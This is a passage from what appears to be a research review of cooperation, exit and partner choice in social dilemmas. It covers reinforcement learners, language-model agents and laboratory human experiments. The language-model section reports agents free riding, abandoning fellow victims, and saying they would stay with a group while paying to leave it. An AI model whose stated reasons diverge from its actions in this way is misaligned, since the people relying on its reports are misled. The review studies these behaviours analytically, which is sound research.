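| Agent always defects | 30 | −19.5 |

A selfish agent should cheat a partner who always cooperates and cooperate with one who retaliates, even though both may have perfect records of cooperation when it meets them. The best evidence of whether an agent is selfish is therefore how it treats partners who don't retaliate.

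Son and colleagues recorded both who chose whom and how games ended. In runs where agents knew each other's identities but saw only one past move, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of games and then fell to about 20%, while exploitation gradually became more common. Agents still preferred not to pick defectors, so their choices alone would have given little sign of either change.

### Punishing a partner who can't be refused

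A cooperator that has to play with whoever picks it may still be able to punish a partner that cheats. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, gave learning agents this option. Under direct punishment, each player could fine its partner after a round. Under third-party punishment, agents that had not played decided whether to fine the players.

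Five agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated each condition 20 times. In half of the conditions, agents picked a partner at the start of every episode, and the partner couldn't refuse. In the other half, the program paired them at random. Agents who picked partners could see everyone's reputation, a running total that changed with each action:

| Action | Change in reputation |
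|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 |
| Defect | −1 |
| Punish a defector | +2 |
| Punish a cooperator | −3 |

Agents could earn a good reputation without cooperating. A defector who punished another defector gained −1 + 2 = 1 point of reputation, the same as a cooperator who punished nobody.

Each fine cost its target 3 points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator, so fines deter it only if

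3 × (chance of a fine for defecting − chance of a fine for cooperating) > 2

The difference between the two chances must be more than two thirds. If agents punish cooperators as often as defectors, the fines deter nobody.

An agent also lost 10 points each time it punished another. In one version of the experiment, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. No population learned to punish in this version, and none became cooperative. Choosing partners by reputation didn't help, even though punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation.

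This seems to conflict with the result of Anastassacos and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate through partner choice alone. But those agents picked partners every round and saw everyone's latest move, while Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents picked once every ten rounds and saw only a lifetime total. Costly punishments during the learning period may also have interfered. Dasgupta and Musolesi didn't test partner choice without a punishment stage, so their experiment can't show which difference mattered. They did test agents who knew reputations and past moves but could neither choose partners nor punish, and all of them ended up defecting.

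In the other version, an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2. Cooperation now became common under every combination of rules:

| Punishment | Final cooperation | Total reward at the end | Effect of adding partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | More cooperation and smaller fluctuations |
| Third-party | Higher | In between | Slightly slower learning |
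| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Slightly slower learning |

Direct punishment did harm at first because agents often fined cooperators. After about episode 140, they learned that fining defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose quickly around episode 350. Third-party punishers were better at targeting defectors early on, but they never fully stopped fining cooperators. Those fines explain why populations with third-party punishment cooperated more but earned less. Partner choice helped under direct punishment partly because agents came to prefer partners who had punished defectors, which gave those partners more games.

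Reputations helped agents choose partners. But when agents could also see reputations while deciding whether to punish, defection spread under both direct and third-party punishment.

In every population with partner choice, agents eventually picked cooperators almost every time, although the level of cooperation differed between populations. Dasgupta and Musolesi take this as a sign that all the populations learned to value cooperators. The result doesn't show why they valued them, because the measure depends only on whether the chosen agent had cooperated for most of the previous episode.

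About 10% of agents were still defecting at the end under direct punishment with partner choice, and they made 10% of the picks. If 98% of all picks went to cooperators, then at least 80% of the defectors' picks did, even if defectors made every pick that went to another defector. None of Dasgupta and Musolesi's eight measures covers how defectors treated the cooperators they picked.

### When only one type learns where to go

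Agents in these experiments could switch from defecting to cooperating. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead fixed each agent as a cooperator or a defector, so agents could learn only where to move. In some runs only the cooperators learned, in others only the defectors, and the agents that weren't learning moved at random. Letting only one side learn comes closer to giving that side an advantage in choosing its partners.

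The population had 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators gave up some of their own payoff to produce a resource that every agent on the patch consumed, and crowding reduced everyone's payoff. Agents could see the amount of resource and the number of other agents on their own patch and the two next to it, but not which agents were cooperators. Defectors could therefore look for cooperators only indirectly, by following the resource.

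When only defectors learned, they spread out more evenly than if they had moved at random. The population's total payoff was 2,205, barely above the 2,199 under random movement. The cooperators were probably hard to exploit more heavily because they kept wandering off, so few rich patches lasted long.

When only cooperators learned, they moved towards richer patches and gathered in large clusters. Patches held seven cooperators on average, and the standard deviation across patches rose from about 2.6 under random movement to about 13 after learning. The cooperators had more of the resource around them, but their average payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23 because the clusters were crowded. An agent had no reason to consider how much its arrival reduced the others' payoffs.

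Zhang and Zhao then penalized agents during training for crowding others. Excluding this penalty, cooperators now earned 3.59 on average, more than under random movement, and defectors had access to less of the resource. Cooperators could therefore benefit from moving together, but selfish learners crowded together too much unless they were penalized for it.

The effect of selfish movers also depended on whom the cooperators had trained with. When Zhang and Zhao put trained defectors among cooperators who had trained only with randomly moving ones, the clusters became much denser and the total payoff fell from 1,759 to 883. The same defectors weakened clusters among cooperators who had trained with them. Testing a selfish agent only with familiar partners may therefore miss much of the harm it can do.

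These agents chose places rather than partners. Moving away didn't end a relationship with any particular agent, and a defector could always follow, so the experiment shows little about how an agent treats a partner who depends on it.

### Learners with unequal alternatives

An outside option can help cooperation when everyone has the same one. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) let agents stay out of a five-player public goods game for a fixed payoff of 1. If everyone contributes 1 unit and the pot is multiplied by r, each player earns r − 1, so full cooperation beats staying out when r is above 2. Cooperation appeared once r reached about 2.02, compared with 3.29 when nobody could stay out.

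The view that exit gives power is about parties whose alternatives to a deal are unequal. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a learner, called the principal, that sets the percentage of output that two other learners, the workers, may keep. The workers differ in skill, but the principal can't observe this and must offer both the same percentage. A worker that refuses earns nothing. Accepting subtracts a fixed amount from a worker's payoff, so a selfish worker should accept only if its share of its output exceeds that amount.

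Such a principal may have reason both to exploit a strong worker and to abandon a weak one. Suppose that accepting an offer costs a worker 0.1. A stronger worker who produces 1 unit should accept any share above 10%, while a weaker worker who produces 0.5 needs more than 20%. The principal does best by offering both just over 20%, which leaves it with almost 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, compared with the 0.9 it could keep from the stronger worker alone. If the weaker worker produces only 0.2, that worker needs more than 50%, and keeping both would leave the principal with less than 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The principal then does better by offering just over 10% and losing the weaker worker.

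Tłuczek and colleagues tested trained principals in the Coin Game, where two workers move around a grid and collect coins. They compared a selfish principal with one that always left the workers two thirds and with one whose reward included a penalty for unequal wealth:

| Principal | Total earnings of all three | Earnings of the poorest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of two thirds for the workers | 45.5 | 11.2 |
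| Penalty for inequality, best setting | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal also did badly. Since nobody earned less than −0.2 on average, it earned at most 3.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.8, while the principal with the fixed contract earned at least 11.2. Tłuczek and colleagues had made the selfish principal learn more slowly than the workers so that it wouldn't cut their shares to nothing before they learned to refuse, but the system collapsed anyway. The researchers argue that workers have little reason to explore and improve when contracts barely cover their costs.

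The selfish principal did less damage in a more complicated game, where workers gathered resources, traded and built houses. Total earnings were 134.5, compared with 180.7 under the fixed contract, and the poorest party earned 17.7 instead of 38.3. The best penalty for inequality raised the total to 306.4, although results varied considerably between runs. The selfish principal didn't learn to offer fair contracts in either game.

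The principal in these games can't replace its workers, so it also depends on them. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) studied learners who could choose among partners and leave others out. Each of five agents had a weight, and a team needed a combined weight of at least 15 to earn a reward. In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward, and everyone on the team had to accept. Agents outside the winning team got nothing.

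A larger weight didn't necessarily give an agent more power. Suppose there are only three agents, with weights of 10, 6 and 5. The agent with 10 can form a winning team with either of the others, but they can't win without it. If the other two have weights of 8 and 7 instead, they can win together, so the agent with 10 has no advantage.

Bachrach and colleagues measured power with the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint reward fairly. It imagines the agents joining a team in random order and gives each one a share equal to its chance of being the one who completes a winning team:

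| Weights | Share for the agent with 10 | Share for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 and 5 | 67% | 17% |
| 10, 8 and 7 | 33% | 33% |

After 500,000 training games, the agents' average shares were generally close to their Shapley values, even in games they hadn't trained on. Stronger agents earned more than weaker ones, but where power was very unequal, the stronger agents earned less than their Shapley values and the weaker agents earned more than theirs.

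A powerful agent could demand more than its Shapley value. In the example with weights of 10, 6 and 5, the two weaker agents could keep undercutting each other until the stronger one took almost everything, much as people competed for a central partner in the exchange networks. The trained agents in very unequal games therefore left a fair amount of their power unused.

The agents were each rewarded only for their own share, so they weren't holding back out of fairness. They don't seem to have misjudged their power either, because the same gap appeared when Bachrach and colleagues told them everyone's Shapley value. Better learners might take more. The researchers suggest that these agents may have failed to find strong negotiating strategies, or that learning at the same time as the others led them to a different outcome.

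An agent's power also depended on reaching partners in time. In another version, agents had to walk to a meeting place to form a team. When the agent with the largest weight started further away, its share fell substantially because the others could form a team before it arrived.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the power view, and it supports the prediction that learners with better alternatives take more. But the agreements were binding, so no agent could cheat its partners after joining them. Neither Bachrach and colleagues nor Tłuczek and colleagues trained pairs in which both partners could cooperate or defect but only one could leave. Training such pairs would test directly whether a selfish learner exploits a cooperative partner who cannot leave.

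## What language-model agents do when they can leave or choose

Language models have already been trained on text about cheating, trust and reputation, so they may not need thousands of games to learn that defectors make bad partners. But an experimenter has to describe the choice of partner in words, and the wording often suggests how to choose.

### Rating partners and cutting links

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), gave language models a system called RepuNet for judging one another. The 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

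After each game, an agent rated its partner's reputation in words and with a score. It then chose whether to form, keep or cut a link to that partner for future games. Agents could also gossip about a partner to another agent, which might then cut its own link to that partner.

Ren and colleagues switched off parts of this system and ran each version five times in three games. In the energy game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to use less electricity. In the investment game, one agent promised another a particular split of the proceeds of an investment, and could then break the promise. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds.

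| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy game | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents could form links in every version, so the table shows the effect of rating partners, not of being free to leave them. Links alone did little for cooperation. In the full version, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and those with bad reputations ended up isolated. This looks like sorting, although Ren and colleagues illustrate it with snapshots from single runs.

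The agents weren't simply acting out the characters in their prompts. Suppose all 20 made the same number of moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the altruistic agents always cooperated, the self-interested ones must have cooperated in at least 86% of their moves to bring the average to 93%. Without reputations or gossip, the altruistic agents could have cooperated in at most 18% of their moves.

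However, the rating prompt may have replaced one instruction with another. The examples that Ren and colleagues print, from the energy game, instruct agents to judge reputation by trustworthiness, willingness to help and cooperate, and competence. Agents are therefore told before every rating that cooperation counts. Because competence counts too, a partner who cooperates but performs badly could lose its reputation, then its links, and so be abandoned. This couldn't be observed in the prisoner's dilemma, because all partners were equally productive.

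Two models from 2025 gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. With RepuNet, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 95% of the time, compared with 10% and 25% without it. Newer models may not respond to reputation in the same way. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested models that couldn't refuse a partner and weren't told to value a good reputation. These models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history.

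### Keeping links to defectors

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played 16 rounds of a public goods game on a network. In each round, an agent either paid 5 cents per neighbour, which gave each neighbour 10 cents, or paid nothing. The program then let agents reconsider a randomly chosen link or add a new one, and its instructions were to base the decision on the other agent's previous action.

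The agents ran on four small, freely available models. In mixed groups with two agents per model, Mistral agents cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi-3 agents at most 37%. A cooperator therefore lost money on a link to a Phi-3 agent, paying 5 cents a round and receiving at most 3.7 cents on average.

The other agents don't seem to have cut their links to the two Phi-3 agents very often. Eight agents can have 28 links between them, and 12 of those connect a Phi-3 agent to an agent running another model. Only two, five or eight links were missing on average by the end, depending on the starting network, so the others can't have shut out both Phi-3 agents. All three networks ended with more links than they started with. When all eight agents ran on the same model, cooperative models gained links and Gemma 3, which often defected, lost them.

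Fardnia and colleagues had no comparison group with fixed links and don't give the number of runs, so their experiment is weak evidence about whether cutting links raises cooperation. It does suggest that small models may keep unprofitable partners even when the prompt points them to the partner's behaviour.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

An agent can also choose the rules it plays under. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that couldn't. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds and could switch groups before each round. Every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members.

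Agents received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, they could spend one of these to give another member one token or take three away. The prompt set no goal but included an instruction to reason about the best strategy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025, five times per model, but only once with o1-preview and once with o3-mini at its high setting.

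| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens contributed out of 20 | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 70% | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 43% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
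| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models that contributed more also tended to choose the group with sanctions, but there were clear exceptions. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose that group but contributed only about half its tokens, while GPT-4o mini chose it much less often and contributed more.

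Sanctions could cost agents more tokens than they gained by cooperating. Without rewards or punishments, an agent would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. For o3-mini at its high setting, that is 40 + 0.6 × 12.6 = 47.5 tokens a round. It earned 37, so sanctions destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round. The agents would have earned more if they had all contributed nothing and used no sanctions. GPT-4o rarely punished, and it earned almost exactly what the formula predicts from its contributions.

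This experiment provides little evidence about sorting because all seven agents in a game ran on the same model. Agents running on a cooperative model had few free riders to get away from, and those running on o1-mini had few cooperators to follow. The models are also old. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas, which fits the decline in cooperation here, but those models couldn't choose a group.

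### Leaving a group under attack

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested much newer models. The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and Chen repeated some of the experiments on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5. Agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. The program then added five rounds of scripted events to each agent's history.

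In one script, two members of the agent's own group turned against it and the rest went along with them. In another, a different group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. Chen then ran six societies of three groups for each OpenAI model, in which agents could spend 3 of their 10 points to change groups.

| Scripted events | Agents that paid to leave |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None on 13 of 15 models |
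| The agent's own group turned on it | 92–100% on 14 of 15 models |
| Another group attacked the agent's group | 100% on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra; 30–72% on o3, o4-mini and the larger GPT-5 models |

Most models paid to leave partners who had treated them badly, and almost never paid to leave without a reason. But when the attacker was another group, the agent's own group had done nothing wrong, and an agent that left was leaving its fellow victims behind. Between 82% and 100% of the agents that left in this situation joined the neutral third group. This is close to abandonment, because they left cooperative partners once staying with them had become a disadvantage.

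Bad treatment by a few members also affected how agents dealt with the rest. After their own group turned on them, agents on 13 of the 15 models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points when they could share them with members who hadn't led the attack. When the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the attackers, the agents' stated attachment to the group recovered more than it did after an apology or repayment. In Hirschman's terms, voice from other members could repair some of the damage that leads to exit.

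### Staying in a poor group

Chen also tested whether agents would leave poor partners for rich ones. Three groups of four started with about 105, 55 and 5 points per member, and everyone could see these amounts. After ten rounds, each agent could move to another group for free and keep its wealth. Agents on eight of the 15 models never moved, and on six others at most 10% did. Between 0% and 8% of the poor agents moved, and they usually explained that their fellow members had been good to them.

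The agents that stayed with weaker partners may have had little to gain by moving, so their choice isn't clear evidence of loyalty. Rich agents kept more of their points and favoured their own group less than poor agents did. With 11 of the 15 models, the poor group gained more than the rich group over the ten rounds, so an agent interested only in points could have had good reason to stay. The game also didn't make cooperation with a poor partner less productive, so it didn't test abandonment in the strict sense.

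An invitation from the richest other group made a large difference for agents on some models. All agents on GPT-4o mini and 93% on GPT-4o accepted, along with about half on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1. At most 3% accepted on six other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, and at most 2% on the three Claude models. An invitation may be a sign that the new partners will be generous, but it is also a suggestion in the prompt, and agents on the models with the highest acceptance rates may have been following it.

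The choices in these experiments had no lasting consequences. Chen's agents made each decision in a separate call, with no memory of earlier decisions of this kind, and the program scripted what happened next. The experiments therefore show when models leave, but not whether the threat of leaving makes their partners behave better.

### Popular partners and similar partners

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick contacts from lists when there was nothing to cooperate on. In one set of simulations, 200 agents joined a network one at a time, and each newcomer saw the existing links. All the models preferred agents who already had many links, the newer models more strongly than GPT-3.5. In other simulations, with 50 agents, the models preferred agents with whom they shared contacts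 or personal traits, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby.

If agents prefer popular partners, they could create unequal power without anyone intending it, because each new link gives a popular agent another alternative partner. An agent could gain this advantage without being more cooperative or productive than others. Papachristou and Yuan didn't attach payoffs to the links, so their simulations can't show whether popular agents would use the advantage.

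Agents' preference for similar partners may not extend to work. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a host agent with an assigned personality chose collaborators from candidates whose capability the experimenters controlled. Hosts chose partners like themselves less often than chance would predict.

### Bargaining with alternatives

Bargaining experiments come closer to testing whether models exploit a partner with worse alternatives. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate over a house in six scenarios that gave the two sides different outside options and time pressure. The models largely ignored these differences in bargaining power and even conceded more when their position was strong.

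Ignoring a poor outside option can be sensible under the outside option principle, but conceding more from a strong position fits neither that principle nor an equal split of the gains. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of outside options and time pressure because the two changed together.

Differences in bargaining skill can affect the outcome even if neither side has better alternatives. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), two models traded offers over how to divide a sum. As the proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 83.35 on average against GPT-4.1 mini, leaving its opponent with much less. A model that bargains badly may therefore be a weaker partner in practice, although its low share doesn't come from dependence.

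Newer models seem to reach deals very readily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which ended in agreement. Perhaps each side always offered enough to make agreeing better than leaving, or perhaps the models tend to agree even when leaving would be better. If a model never walks away, its partner has little reason to take that model's outside option into account.

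### Are the models repeating what they have read?

The prisoner's dilemma and its best-known strategies appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model that leaves defectors might be repeating what it has read. Neutral labels, such as the "action a" and "action b" that Tonini and Galke used, remove the familiar wording, but a model might still recognize the game from its payoffs.

A better test gives the model evidence that contradicts the well-known result. People famously favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen gave agents scripted histories in which their own group had favoured the other one. Agents on all 15 OpenAI models then favoured the other group too, by between 0.8 and 9 points out of 10. The three Claude models did the same. This is good evidence that the agents were responding to what they had seen, at least when sharing points. Chen didn't run a similar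 reversal for leaving, such as a history in which agents who left defectors always ended up worse off.

Models also fail to reproduce some well-known results from experiments with people. Contributions in public goods games usually decline over the rounds, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of 12 models. Models do not reliably follow game theory either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) paired models with scripted partners who made every contribution a loss, and none of the models settled on contributing nothing. Two kept contributing after the outcome was certain. Fixed habits may explain this behaviour better than memorised answers.

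Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar lack of response when they changed the payoffs. With all seven agents in one group, a higher multiplier makes contributing cheaper, because the contributor gets more of each token back:

| Multiplier | Returned to the contributor per token | Share contributed by Llama 3.3 70B | Share contributed by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 94% | 20% |
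| 1.6 | 0.23 | 94% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.36 | 94% | 7% |

Llama contributed the same share throughout, and o1-mini contributed least when contributing reduced its own payoff the least. The results for multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5 come from single runs, so o1-mini's pattern may be due to chance.

### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation more than the payoffs do. In experiments by Fardnia and colleagues, agents cooperated 65% of the time under a neutral prompt, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own. The selfish instruction may have raised cooperation because the agents reasoned that cooperating would help them keep their neighbours, or because the small models misjudged what would make them rich.

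Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a community project. Llama behaved as before, but o1-mini's free riding (contributing at most a quarter of its tokens) fell from 69% to 46% of its moves. It chose the group with sanctions about as often under the story (29%) as under the original prompt (28%). The story called this group "Accountable" and mentioned the community's overall success, so it wasn't a neutral rewording. These results also come from single runs.

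Chen tried four wordings of the sharing task. With a plain-prose version, past treatment no longer affected GPT-4.1 mini, but it affected the nine stronger models under every wording. Conclusions about small models, including the one used for most of the RepuNet results, are therefore especially likely to depend on the exact prompt. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) studied agents who chose where to move when their own interests conflicted with the group's. There, however, models divided into a self-interested type and an altruistic type under all the prompts tested.

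### Stated reasons and actual choices

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o categorise models' explanations for their choice of group. The four models that became more cooperative over time said they wanted to encourage cooperation in 83% of their explanations, compared with 29% for o1-mini. The four models and o1-mini both mentioned maximising their payoff about 94% of the time, so a selfish-sounding reason does little to predict what a model will do. Only 20% of o1-mini's explanations mentioned free riding, fewer than mentioned avoiding risk (37%) or complexity (27%).

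The agents' reasons matched their choices fairly well, but this doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices. The program put each agent's earlier explanations back into its prompt, which may have encouraged the agent to stay consistent with them.

Chen found a much larger gap between what agents said and what they did. In societies of three groups, no agent on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would switch groups when another group attacked its own, but all of them paid to move when offered the chance. The offer alone can't explain this, since agents on most models turned it down after neutral events. After a move, 79–89% of agents on GPT-5.2, o4-mini and one version of GPT-5.6 still said they preferred their old group, while giving more points to strangers from the new one.

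A model may describe a consequence correctly and still give it little weight. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a resource voted on laws, some of which would exile a member. The agents were reluctant to pass these laws, but delaying the exile removed 84% of that reluctance, even though two thirds of the explanations in the delayed condition mentioned the exile. Agents protected themselves more than they protected others only when the ballot named the member at risk. When it didn't, they approved their own exile as often as another member's.

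## Who leaves and who is chosen in human experiments

People in laboratory social dilemmas play for real money, and they bring habits of trust, fairness and revenge with them. In the experiments below, everyone has the same payoffs and the same right to leave or choose, so if some people leave more often or attract more partners than others, it is because of how they behave.

### Leaving compared with staying

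In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Bo-Yu Zhang and colleagues had 264 students at Beijing Normal University play the prisoner's dilemma for at least 60 rounds. On a simplified scale, mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 3, and cooperating with a defector −1. Some students kept the same partner but had a 1 in 6 chance of being separated after each round. Others could also choose to leave after any round, and the rest got a new partner every round.

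| Rule | Cooperation in rounds 1–10 | Cooperation in rounds 51–60 | Average over 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chance separates partners | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Either partner can also leave | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partner every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

Whether the option to leave appears to help cooperation depends on what it replaces. It lets people keep a good partner when they would otherwise meet a stranger every round, but it lets them escape retaliation when they would otherwise have to stay with the same partner.

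Retaliation could be a strong deterrent with these payoffs. Over an average partnership of six rounds, someone who always defects against a Tit-for-Tat player earns 3 points, all in the first round, whereas cooperating would earn 12.

The students who could leave cooperated less, whereas in the simulations by Graser and colleagues the option to leave never lowered average cooperation. Part of the benefit in those simulations was that leaving gave populations an extra way out of universal defection. The students in Beijing had less need of one because they cooperated in more than half of their choices from the start. The experiment also had only one session with fixed partners and one with strangers, so the size of the gaps may partly reflect who happened to be in them. In Boone and Macy's card game, the option to leave did not change the overall rate of cooperation.

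### Who leaves whom

Cooperators lose the most by staying with a defector, so they might be expected to do most of the leaving. Two experiments recorded who left whom. In one of them, described in *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, Yunkyu Sohn and colleagues had 150 people in Seoul play with several partners at once for 20 rounds. Two people played only if each proposed to the other, so anyone could end a partnership by not proposing again. Having many partners cost more in two of the four sessions than in the other two.

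| | Beijing | Seoul, low cost | Seoul, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator leaves a cooperator | 6% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Cooperator leaves a defector | 33% | 62% | 57% |
| Defector leaves a cooperator | 35% | 60% | 52% |
| Defector leaves a defector | 43% | 74% | 72% |

The Seoul figures are simple averages over the first 19 rounds and cover only people who had treated all their partners the same way in the previous round.

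Defectors were more likely to leave than cooperators, whichever kind of partner they had. Cooperators rarely left without a reason, while defectors left between a third and three fifths of the partners who had just cooperated with them. In Seoul, where each person could make only 20 proposals a round, defectors may have left because they expected a refusal. That can't explain the behaviour in Beijing, where agreeing to continue carried no penalty even if the partner left. Those defectors apparently preferred a stranger to someone they had just cheated, perhaps because they expected revenge.

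Defectors also tended to prefer cooperative partners, though much less strongly than cooperators did. Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the students who could leave were significantly more likely to leave a defector than a cooperator, and only 3% did the reverse. As with the reinforcement learners, being more likely to leave defectors is only weak evidence that a person will cooperate.

A model like the earlier one predicts that 82% of choices in Beijing would be cooperative, compared with the 56% observed. The students ended only 56% of the pairs with one defector and 67% of the pairs with two, whereas the model assumes they end all of them, so defectors kept more of their partners than in the model.

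The students also ended 10% of the pairs in which both had cooperated. This lowered the probability that a cooperative pair would continue from 0.83, with chance separations alone, to 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75, and cut the average length of these partnerships from six rounds to four. With these payoffs, the model's stable mixture exists only if cooperative partnerships last more than four rounds, so leaving probably wasn't the only thing sustaining cooperation. Some students stayed and answered defection with defection, while others kept cooperating with a partner who had defected, perhaps to encourage better behaviour.

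In Seoul, 96% of partnerships between two cooperators continued to the next round. A likely reason is that people there could have several partners at once. In Beijing, a student who wanted to try another partner had to give up the current one.

### Keeping defectors out

In the Seoul experiment, two cooperators paired together earned 75 points each, two defectors earned 25 each, and a cooperator paired with a defector earned nothing. Having k partners cost 4.4 × (k − 1)² points a round in the low-cost sessions and twice that in the high-cost ones, so five partners cost about 70 points in the former and 141 in the latter.

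Cooperation began at 54% and rose, whereas it usually declines in experiments where people can't choose their partners. Over the first 19 rounds, it averaged 60% in the low-cost sessions and 76% in the high-cost ones. Sohn and colleagues suggest that higher costs helped because people needed fewer partners. Someone who cooperated with cooperators did best with ten partners at the low cost and five at the high cost, and five are easier to find.

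Higher costs also make bad partners less worth keeping. At the high cost, adding a third partner costs 8.8 × (4 − 1) = 26.4 points, slightly more than the 25 points from mutual defection. At the low cost, it costs 13.2 points, so even a third partnership between defectors yields a net gain. The comparison is weak because there were only two sessions at each cost, and one of the high-cost sessions already started at 67% cooperation.

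Few of the committed defectors seem to have started cooperating. In the first round, 45 people defected on all their partners and 48 cooperated with all of them. By round 17, the numbers were 36 and 78. Most of the new full cooperators must have been people who had earlier cooperated with some partners and defected on others, or who had no partners. Defectors made more proposals than cooperators, but others accepted fewer of their offers, so defectors played fewer games and counted for less in the cooperation rate.

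Defectors earned more than cooperators in the early rounds and less in the later ones. Some then tried to cooperate, but often could not become partners with the cooperators, who already had enough. This fits Hauk and Nagel's argument about mutual consent. Excluding defectors gives people a strong incentive to cooperate early, but it gives a person who started badly little reason to improve.

Cooperators became more forgiving once they had good partners, although they could have used these alternatives to be stricter. In the first six rounds of the low-cost sessions, they proposed again to about 16% of the partners who had defected, and in later rounds to about 48%. Sohn and colleagues suggest that people with several reliable partners could risk giving a defector another chance.

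Everyone knew that round 20 was the last. In that round, 108 people defected on all their partners and only 14 cooperated with all of them. Much of the earlier cooperation must therefore have been a way to keep partners, which had no benefit in the last round. Zhang and colleagues avoided this effect by ending their sessions at a random point after round 60.

### Changing contacts in a network

Theoretical models suggested that cooperation could survive in a fixed network because cooperators form clusters. According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, experiments with people indicate that network structure alone isn't enough. Letting people change their contacts has worked better. This may be because selfish people cooperate to attract and keep profitable partners, or because people who care about others find each other.

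Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, tried to separate these explanations. They classified people as egoistic or prosocial before the experiment, then put them into networks that were all egoistic, all prosocial, or half of each. They expected changing networks to increase cooperation only when the networks included prosocial people, and concluded that a prosocial orientation fosters cooperation. The collapse of cooperation in the last round in Seoul suggests that strategic cooperation also matters.

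How behaviour spreads also fits the strategic explanation. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that people in fairly fixed networks copied both cooperation and selfishness from their neighbours. When people had more control over their contacts, they still copied selfishness but were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. Someone who wants to attract partners has a reason to cooperate even among selfish neighbours.

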